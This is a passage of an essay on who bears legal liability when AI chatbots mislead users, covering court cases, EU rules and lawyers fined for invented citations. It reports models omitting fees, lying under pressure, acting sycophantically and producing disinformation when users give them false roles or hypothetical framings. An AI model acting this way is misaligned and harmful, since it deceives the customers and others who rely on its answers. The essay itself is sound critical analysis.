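Testing has limits too. If 100 independent test conversations produce no misleading answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a company with 100,000 similar conversations a year, that would mean up to about 3,000 misleading answers. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 test conversations with no failures, and it might have to repeat them after every update.

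The objection is stronger because deployers may be unable to recover their payouts from the developer. A&O Shearman calls companies between the foundation-model developer and the customer the "squeezed middle" for this reason. A small shop that rents a model on a large AI company's standard terms could end up paying for a defect it had no power to fix.

This is a strong argument about who should ultimately bear the loss, but a weaker one against letting the customer claim from the shop. A grocer does not need to know how scales work to check them with a one-kilogram weight. A deployer can likewise compare the chatbot's answers with its own terms, choose another model if too many are wrong, and keep checking real conversations after launch. It can also stop the model from answering some questions freely. If a customer mentions leaving, for example, the software could display a paragraph that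 lawyers wrote about the fee.

The case for holding the deployer responsible is weaker when its chatbot answers questions unrelated to its business. If someone asks the subscription chatbot whether a supplement treats anxiety, the deployer has no special knowledge of the answer. It can still fairly be criticised for letting a customer-service chatbot give medical advice, but it had less reason to anticipate a mistake about the supplement than one about its own fee.

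### Default settings and slanted prompts

Suppose two companies charge the same cancellation fee and rent the same model, and both chatbots give the same misleading answer. One company kept the supplier's default instructions and added nothing about fees. The other told its chatbot "do not mention fees unless asked".

Customers of both companies have similar claims for negligent misrepresentation, since each company put forward a chatbot that misled people about the company's own terms. A customer of the company with the default settings would have to show that it carelessly failed to do something, such as test the chatbot or give it the terms. That company might have a good defense if it had tested the model and found that it nearly always disclosed the fee.

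The company that wrote the slanted prompt has a harder case to defend because its customer can point to a particular sentence and ask an expert to test how it affects the chatbot's answers. If the effect is large, the company can't blame the omission on the model alone. The wording is also evidence of purpose, which a deceit claim needs. Default settings rarely provide such evidence.

A deployer can still be at fault for using a supplier's default instructions. The supplier may have written them to favour sales, and a company that installs them without reading them has been careless with its customers. A deployer is also at fault if it keeps a default after being warned about it. If Air Canada had left its chatbot unchanged after acknowledging the misleading words in February 2023, it could not have called the same answer to another grieving traveller in March an oversight.

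## When is the developer responsible for a false or misleading output?

A deployer can check its chatbot's answers against its own terms, but it usually can't retrain a model that has learned to reassure people. The developer can retrain it and may have measured the problem before release. But the developer did not write the system prompt and has no contract with the customer, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doubts that the developer is making a statement to the customer.

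Courts have said little about a developer in that position. In the best-known cases, the main defendant both built the AI and ran the product, so judges had little need to separate the two roles. Two of these cases, one in Georgia and one in Munich, had opposite results.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 and lost in May 2025. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The journalist checked the real complaint and never published the accusation.

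Judge Tracie Cason ruled against Walters without a trial on several grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, according to the order as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). The journalist also admitted that he had not believed the accusation, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes, so the false answer did not mislead him.

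Walters also failed to prove fault. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company worked to reduce hallucinations and warned users about them, according to Big Law Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT's alleged false output*. Walters had no evidence that a careful developer would have done more. Cason refused to hold that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself, because developers would then be liable for every error. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, which he could not do.

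Finally, Walters conceded that the answer had not harmed him, and Georgia law barred him from claiming punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The journalist's disbelief would not help OpenAI if a more trusting reader saw a false accusation against someone else. OpenAI's warnings might still protect it, and this is the most questionable part of the ruling. Walters called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a rumour after admitting that it may be untrue (quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)). He had a point, because a warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help readers find the false ones.

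The finding on negligence matters more to developers, but it depended on the evidence, and Walters could not show what a careful developer would have achieved. A claimant today could point to the large differences in how often leading models guess, and ask why the defendant's model guesses so much more than a competitor's.

### The Munich injunction against Google

In January 2026, when users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam. Anyone who accepted the suggestion could see an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary, which began by answering yes. It accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and linked it to unrelated companies. One cited source, a law firm's warning about another business, never mentioned the publisher.

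The publisher and a related company asked the Munich Regional Court for an interim injunction. On 28 May, the court granted most of their request, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

German law had long protected search engines. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine operator must act only once it learns of an obvious violation, because it cannot be expected to check the whole web. Google wanted the same protection for its AI overviews, but the Munich court refused because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court treated these claims as Google's own statements, since Google offered the AI to users and only Google could influence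 its algorithms. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the accusations.

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that someone who makes a false statement is not excused just because readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. It added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links behind it.

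The publisher did not win everything. The court rejected its objection to one accusation because the words did not appear in the overview and were at most a conclusion that readers might draw. Under German law, an implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and the reader can hardly avoid drawing it. This form of protection is therefore better suited to false statements than to answers that mislead through emphasis or omission. (A misled customer would rely on consumer or contract law instead.)

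### Why did OpenAI win and Google lose?

The cases differed in several ways that affected the result:

| | *Walters* | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | Damages | An order to stop |
| Fault required | Actual malice, because Walters was a public figure | None |
| Reader considered | A reasonable person in the journalist's position | A reasonable member of the public |
| Warnings | Repeated warnings to the journalist | None in the overview, according to the court |
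| Complaint before the lawsuit | None | By letter, email and online form |

Most of the difference comes from the law. Even if Judge Cason had treated the output as the company's own statement, as the Munich court did, Walters would still have lost because he proved neither fault nor loss. In Germany he could have sought an order barring OpenAI from repeating the statement without proving either. German courts generally presume that someone who has made an unlawful statement might repeat it, so OpenAI would have had to rebut that presumption.

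Differences between the products also help explain the different outcomes. A journalist who was testing ChatGPT against a document he had in front of him had good reason to doubt its output. Someone who searches for a shop and sees "yes" above the results has less reason for doubt, especially without a warning. The Munich court did not decide whether repeated warnings would have protected Google from liability. But its point about usefulness also applies to chatbots, since few people would use one if they had to look up every answer themselves.

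Both rulings come from first-instance courts and do not bind other judges. The Munich order is also only interim, although Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists it as in force.

### What a complaint changes

The publisher's lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February and also emailed it. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints at that email address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

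The Munich court considered whether a company should have to check an AI summary only after someone complains. It did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained by email and through the form. But it rejected Google's argument that a complaint should count only if the violation is obvious at first sight. Google could compare its summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone, but had not done so even after the complaint.

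A later version of the overview told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which suggests that a correction was possible. The change did not end the case, because the system might repeat the old accusations and Google had not made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent this.

A complaint is even more important where the claimant has to prove fault. A developer can plausibly say that it could not have predicted a particular false statement about a particular person, but once it has received a complaint, it has to explain how it responded. This is why Robby Starbuck's suit against Google relies partly on his earlier letters.

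Which response is reasonable depends on the problem. A company that runs the product can block or correct answers about a named person fairly quickly, but fixing a general tendency, such as leaving out fees, may require retraining the model.

Waiting for complaints also leaves out people who never learn what a chatbot tells others about them. A publisher that searches for its own name still can't see the private conversations in which a chatbot might call it a fraud.

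### Negligence and the missing duty

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Yale law professor Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract.) He prefers negligence to stricter rules because it can adapt to models with many uses, but he thinks it currently leaves some victims with no claim against the developer.

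The main gap in liability concerns people who lose only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on an inaccurate audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared. He could not recover his loss from them in negligence because they had no special relationship with him. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making convincing remarks about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader. Under the same rule, a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats customers may not be liable for their losses.

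He proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose actions would be fraud, or another intentional wrong, if a person did them. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness. His best argument is that a developer has made the agent and its tendencies, so it is more closely connected to the agent than an employer is to an employee. New York's highest court has already allowed a claim, in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), that an investment bank carelessly supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider, when it knew or should have known that the employee was a risk.

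The new duty can be hard to apply because fraud depends on a state of mind. A human sales agent who says "you can cancel at any time" without ever having heard of a cancellation fee has made an honest mistake. To decide whether the same words from a chatbot "would be fraud", a court must decide what a human in its place would have known. That is fairly easy if the chatbot had the terms and hid the fee only from people who were about to leave. If it never had the terms, the comparison suggests carelessness, which the duty would not cover. The duty would therefore be more useful against models that lie under pressure, as many did in KnownLieBench, than against models that make ordinary errors.

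Ramakrishnan also considers a small business whose customer-service model malfunctions and makes an offer that a customer relies on. He sees a plausible case for letting the customer sue the developer, partly because neither contract law nor agency law seems to make the business liable. Businesses may be easier to hold liable than he suggests, since Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice. A claim against the developer would matter most if the business had no money or could show that it had been careful.

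### Should a bad answer be enough to reach a jury?

Even if the developer owes a duty of care, a claimant has to prove that it breached that duty. The developer holds the evidence, and many of the experts who could interpret it have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "malfunction doctrine". If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the claimant could put the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

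Courts already allow similar inferences. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who could not say what had gone wrong inside. The court accepted the accident itself as evidence of negligence, because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

Language models differ from barrels because even careful developers release models that make mistakes. One false answer in a thousand is weak evidence of negligence, and *Walters* shows that a court may refuse to infer fault from an error alone. Ramakrishnan's main examples are much more serious, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide. The doctrine is less convincing for a single missing fee, but it could apply to a pattern of omissions. If a customer's expert asks about cancellation 100 times and the chatbot omits the fee in 60 answers, it seems fair to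 ask the companies that built and deployed it for an explanation.

Comparing the model with a human professional does not always give a simpler standard. Ramakrishnan points out that if most competent doctors use the same model for a diagnosis, their error rate will largely be the model's own. The model would then meet the standard however often it was wrong.

### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

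Under product liability law, a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The leading American ruling on chatbots came from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character A.I. app. Garcia alleged that the app was defective and that its makers had deceived users.

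Judge Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, at a stage when she had to accept Garcia's allegations as true. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms. She did not extend this to "ideas or expressions within the app". The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is broader than the ruling.

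That distinction is a problem for a claimant whose only complaint is a false answer, because an answer looks like an expression. The claimant could reply that rewarding a model in training for reassuring people is a design choice, like leaving out an age check. Conway's reasoning that design defects had made the harmful conversations possible gives this reply some support, but she did not have to decide whether a training reward is such a defect.

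Google's position in the case is closer to that of a separate developer. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, knew from its own research that it was dangerous, and supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies. Conway let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company, distinguishing these services from those Twitter offered to everyone in *Taamneh*. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses the theory that a company like Google can be liable as the manufacturer of a component, much as a brake maker can be liable for a defective car.

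These questions never reached a trial because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, as Ramakrishnan records. The order shows that such claims can survive an early challenge, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove their allegations.

### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, which includes AI systems. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not fault. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. This rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. A developer whose defective model forms part of another company's product can be liable alongside that company. Free and open-source software supplied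 outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The directive covers a limited range of losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless it is the defective product itself or only for professional use | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data, unless for professional use | Yes |
| Purely financial loss, such as an unexpected fee | No |
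| Damage to reputation alone | No |

A customer could not use it to recover a 120-euro cancellation fee, however defective the chatbot was, and it would not have helped the Munich publisher either.

Someone injured by following dangerous medical advice would have suffered a loss that product liability covers, but the advice might not count as a product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a painful reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. The new directive likewise states that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example.

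A developer would probably argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The injured person has a good argument that a dangerous answer can be a failure of the software, because a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, whereas a newspaper works the same way whatever its columnist writes. The Court of Justice has not yet decided between these arguments.

Europeans with purely financial losses must therefore rely mainly on contract law, consumer law and national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

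### What the company said and what the model said

Consumer-protection agencies can act without proving an intent to deceive, and some have begun to use this power against a developer. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a state court. The suits rely on state consumer-protection laws (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026) and seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

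The suits combine claims about what OpenAI said with claims about what ChatGPT said, and the two kinds of claim need different evidence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made both in one sentence when she accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot gave "dangerous medical advice".

If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for children, people at the company chose those words, so the states do not have to attribute a machine's output to anyone. ChatGPT's answers are still relevant because they may prove the safety claim wrong, but a few bad answers might not be enough if the company had promised only to reduce the risk. Florida's suit, filed in June, includes a legal claim of this kind. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the suit asks a court, among other things, to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

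For the medical advice itself, the states must show that OpenAI is responsible for what its model told people. This is easier than it would be against a developer that only sells other companies access to its models, because OpenAI also runs ChatGPT. *Garcia* also helps them somewhat, because Judge Conway accepted that characters' insistence that they were real people could amount to deceptive conduct by the company that had developed and promoted them.

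The states also allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This is close to an accusation of deliberate sycophancy. The same accusation could be made against a company that only develops models, since the developer chooses what training rewards. To prove it, the states would need internal evidence about why OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and what the company knew about the effects.

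OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The second point is a fair answer to a claim about an isolated bad reply, but a weaker one to a claim about advertising, because a company that knows its product is imperfect can describe it more carefully.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" that the draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

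The proposal seems better suited to an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer than to a chatbot that misleads its own user, who may not count as a third party. Someone like Walters might count as one, but a court would still have to treat a false statement as an "action". Still, because of the word "unintended", a developer could not escape liability just by showing that it never wanted the result.

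### The case against developer liability

A developer of a general-purpose model can object that it doesn't know how its customers will use the model. They may use the same model to write poems, check contracts and answer questions about cancellation fees. Ramakrishnan accepts a version of this objection as an argument against strict liability. A developer that pays for all the harm its model causes, but receives only part of the benefit, may withhold features that would do more good than harm.

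Making developers liable for every false statement about a person could also suppress true information, because their easiest solution might be a model that refuses to discuss named people at all. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises Judge Conway for giving only cursory attention to the First Amendment before declining to hold that a model's output is speech. She had left the question open for later in the case, but the case settled before she answered it. The Munich court considered Google's freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

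The third objection is that liability would cost developers too much. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that lawsuits will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That could happen if developers must pay for every error, but courts should ask for evidence. Google's lawyers told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, and the court replied that they had done nothing to substantiate this.

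These objections are much weaker if the developer measured the tendency before release. Suppose its testers found that the model failed to mention a known charge in 30 of 100 conversations about leaving a service. The developer can then foresee that some company's customers will get an unexpected bill, even if it doesn't know about the subscription company. A fix would also pose little threat to speech, because it would give users more information.

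Cost can be compared with harm. A well-known American test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the model handles a million such conversations a year, and retraining would reduce the omission rate from 30% to 2%. If one in ten of the customers who were not told about a charge loses €120 as a result, the expected saving is:

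1,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.10 × €120 = €3.36 million a year

Retraining that cost €2 million would then be worthwhile in the first year. If it cost €20 million, or made the model worse at other tasks, a clear warning to deployers might be the more reasonable precaution. The figures are invented, but a developer can make a similar estimate if it has measured the tendency, and would otherwise be guessing.

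This gives developers a reason not to test their models. A test result that shows 30 omissions in 100 is useful to the engineers, but also to any customer who sues. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most serious problems with relying on lawsuits to govern AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that do not employ independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and ultimately wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly.

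Until then, a developer that ran the test may be easier to sue than a competitor that did not. Claimants can reduce the competitor's advantage by testing its model themselves, if it is still available.

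## When does responsibility pass to the user?

The developer and the deployer would both have a stronger defence if they could blame the customer for her 120-euro bill, but they have little basis for doing so, because she asked an ordinary question and believed the answer. Other users bear responsibility, ranging from slight to complete, when they ignore warnings, pass false answers on to people who trust them, or ask for falsehoods on purpose.

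### An innocent leading question

The customer who asked "So I can leave whenever I like?" is a victim, and the legal principle of reasonable reliance protects her. A court would consider whether a sensible person in her position would have believed the answer, and she could say that the company's own chatbot was describing its terms.

It would be harsh to blame her wording, even though sycophantic models tend to go along with what a user suggests. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that every prompt carries the user's assumptions into the answer, so responsible users should invite the model to express uncertainty and disagreement. That is good advice for someone writing a policy report, but customers don't ask a shop assistant for the strongest evidence that they aren't free to leave, and they shouldn't have to ask a chatbot for it. Germani and Spitale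 partly accept this, as they want systems to make an answer's sources easier to inspect when users lack the knowledge to judge it.

A user's reliance on an AI system is harder to defend when the stakes are high and better advice is available. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could argue that a reasonable person would have seen a doctor, and he could reply that the advice kept him from seeing one. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied heavily on chatbots' answers even when the answers were false. This research helps to show that a developer can foresee such reliance, but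 not that the reliance is reasonable.

### Ignoring a clear warning

Suppose the chatbot had added, "A cancellation fee may apply, so check section 7 of your contract first." A customer who ignored that would be careless. If she sued for negligent misrepresentation, a court might decide that her reliance was unreasonable and award her nothing. Or it might reduce her compensation for contributory fault, meaning that her own carelessness helped to cause the loss.

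Her carelessness would matter less if the company had been dishonest. In 2002 the House of Lords held in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* that a victim's carelessness does not reduce damages for deceit. Even without fraud, missing a chance to check does not always defeat a claim. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor overstated the income of his practice to a man who was buying his house and joining the practice. The buyer could have found the truth in the solicitor's papers but did not study them, and the Court of Appeal still let him out of the contract.

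### Disclaimers and terms of service

A warning about section 7 is useful because, unlike "AI can make mistakes", it tells the customer what to check. Courts disagree about how much protection general cautions give. Such cautions helped OpenAI against Mark Walters, but Google's argument that users know to be careful did not persuade the Munich court.

Terms of service are part of a contract, so they can also decide which party bears a loss. In *Whodunit?* (*Arizona State Law Journal*, 2026), Pearson expects developers and the companies that market their models to settle such disputes through indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses. Terms imposed on consumers are weaker. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair terms unenforceable against consumers and prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

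A disclaimer or contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it. If a landlord uses a chatbot to write a listing that hides the damp, his contract with the developer might make him responsible for everything he publishes. That contract would not stop the tenants from suing the developer, but the developer could then try to recover from him anything it had to pay them.

Disclaimers may also conflict with advertising. Pearson points out that companies market AI as simple and user-friendly, which discourages people from learning how it works. If the subscription company advertises "instant answers about your contract", a line in its terms telling customers not to rely on those answers is unlikely to protect it much. The FTC's view that fine print may not correct a misleading impression would count against the company.

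### Passing on an unchecked answer

A user who passes a false answer to someone else becomes partly responsible for it. The clearest examples are lawyers who have filed invented citations in court, starting with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). One of the plaintiff's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and another, Peter LoDuca, signed a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz said that he "just never could imagine" that ChatGPT would make up cases. He had asked it whether the cases were real, and it had answered that he could find them in legal databases.

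In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" in making sure their filings are accurate. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. LawNext's *Court imposes sanctions on lawyers who filed bogus cases* (2023) reports that they also had to notify their client and every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion.

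The penalty was for bad faith, not carelessness alone. Castel based that finding on "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, according to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. He wrote that the case "would look quite different" if the truth had come out soon after the first questions about the citations.

Many others have since made the same mistake. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, up from the 712 reported the previous December in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools.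 With few exceptions, he counts only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so his total omits fakes that nobody noticed.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Courts are more lenient with them than with lawyers. In the entries for late April 2026 in Charlotin's database, they mostly received warnings, while several lawyers had to pay $1,000 or more for similar mistakes. Courts are stricter with lawyers because lawyers owe the court and their clients a professional standard of care that ordinary people do not.

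Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a transcript and other material from a client's murder trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and filed an appeal brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood how far AI could hallucinate, and that one of the justices asked him whether he watched the news.

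### Why the lawyer and not the developer?

These rulings don't mean that the developer was blameless, because the judges were enforcing rules on the people who file documents, and OpenAI was not a party to the cases. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This applies whether a trainee or a chatbot wrote the first draft.

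The rule makes sense because a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes without knowing anything about language models, whereas a developer cannot inspect every brief that its users write. Buying a specialist product does not remove the duty to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Charlotin's database includes a lawyer who had to pay $1,001 after using one such product, CoCounsel.

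The duty applies to everyone who puts their name to the document. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief, but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, which reduced his penalty without excusing the breach.

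In a pending Illinois case, the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over court filings that Graciela Dela Torre allegedly prepared with ChatGPT. Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI was practising law without a licence. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that the insurer chose a statute written for unlicensed individuals over one that expressly bans companies from providing legal services. Even if the claim fails because of that choice, the argument for developer responsibility is better here than in *Mata*, because no lawyer handled the filings.

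People outside the professions can also be careless with other people's reputations or money. How carefully they should check an AI system's answer depends on what they do with it. If the journalist in *Walters* had printed ChatGPT's accusation unchecked, he would have been the obvious person for Walters to sue.

### Asking for a falsehood

A user who sets out to obtain a falsehood and deceive someone with it, like the landlord with the damp flat, is culpable because of that intent.

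A user who intends to influence someone may not intend to deceive them, though. In an English case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer uploaded a transcript of the mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim's statement "to achieve the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking" effect. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, records that the Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. The officer may have believed every fact in the statement. But a court expects a victim's statement to express the victim's own feelings, so one that a machine wrote for maximum effect can mislead the judge even if its facts are right.

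A developer has a much stronger defense when the user acted deliberately. Pearson cites a remark in *Mobley v. Workday* that a software vendor would not be liable if a customer intentionally manipulated harmless software to discriminate. But the developer's safeguards still matter. Germani and Spitale review research in which users got models to produce disinformation by giving them false roles or presenting the request as hypothetical. In that research, politeness alone also made models more compliant. If a polite request is enough to get past a safeguard, the developer may have been careless too.

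Someone who asks for a falsehood cannot claim to have been misled by it. If a customer tells a company's subscription chatbot to say that cancelling is free, then sends the company a screenshot and demands a refund, he has no claim for misrepresentation because he never relied on the answer.

### Whom do users blame?

Users often, but not always, blame the company. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios, each of which paired a manipulative answer with a neutral one. If participants saw manipulation, the interviewers asked who was responsible for it.

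When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When it produced a list of academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery, including one who said that users "just blindly trust" the model. Some participants blamed more than one party, and one thought that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area".

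Participants seem to have blamed the company most when the deception looked designed, and the model more when it looked like a malfunction. But these were hypothetical judgements from a small, young group, many studying computing or related subjects. The study also treated "company/developers" as a single category, so it cannot show whether people would blame the subscription company or its supplier. The participants did not judge a lawyer who had filed the invented references in court, and they might have been much less forgiving of him.

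Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised the excessive flattery as manipulative, even though the interviewers had asked them to look for manipulation. A court should therefore hesitate to say that an ordinary user ought to have noticed it.

### A shield for careless users

Pearson would not hold users liable for mere negligence. If an AI system does something that amounts to a tort or a crime while someone is using it, the user would be liable only if they were at least reckless, meaning that the possibility of the wrong occurred to them and they ignored it. He gives the sympathetic example of a grandparent who runs a small blog and unknowingly posts a defamatory hallucination that goes viral.

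A claimant could overcome the shield by proving that the user had expertise in AI, had already seen the same model do something similar, or had deliberately chosen a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous. Otherwise, liability would pass to the developer or, if a different company had brought the model to market, to that company. Pearson argues that these companies can prevent accidents more efficiently, because they know which uses cause trouble and can block only those. A worried user might avoid anything that seemed risky, including many harmless uses.

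This is a reasonable argument for the blogger, but it works badly when the user is a careless professional. If Aarons did not know how badly ChatGPT could hallucinate, he may never have considered the danger, in which case he was not reckless in Pearson's sense. The justice's question about the news suggests that Aarons should have known, but failing to know would be negligence, which the shield excuses. Schwartz would have had the same protection for the first brief in *Mata*, though probably not after others had questioned the cases.

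The shield would clearly cover a client's negligence claim against a lawyer, but it may not cover court sanctions, since breaking a procedural rule is not necessarily a tort or a crime. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. A client who lost a good case like this would normally sue the lawyer. Under the shield, she might have to sue the developer instead, and the developer could reply that her lawyer should have looked up the citations.

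The exception for expertise also depends on the wrong kind of knowledge. The lawyer in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had to pay $2,500 over false quotations. He would lose his protection under the exception, while a colleague who had avoided learning anything about AI would keep it, although both knew how to read a case. Pearson also suggests that companies could defeat the shield by making new users complete a tutorial on AI's shortcomings. If every developer did that, even the blogger would lose her protection after a few minutes of training.

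Pearson finds support in *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a judge imposed no sanctions over invented cases from Google's Bard despite negligence that was "perhaps even" gross. However, it was the client, Michael Cohen, who had used Bard, and his lawyer filed the cases believing another lawyer had found them. The lawyer who filed them was mistaken about where the cases came from, not about how AI works, and the judge could spare him under the existing rules because he had acted in good faith.

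A narrower shield would be easier to defend. It could protect people using AI privately but exclude anyone whose job includes checking the information they pass on. Even then, a person the blogger had defamed would need a realistic claim against the developer, and *Walters* suggests she might not have one.

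## How can responsibility be divided when all three contributed?

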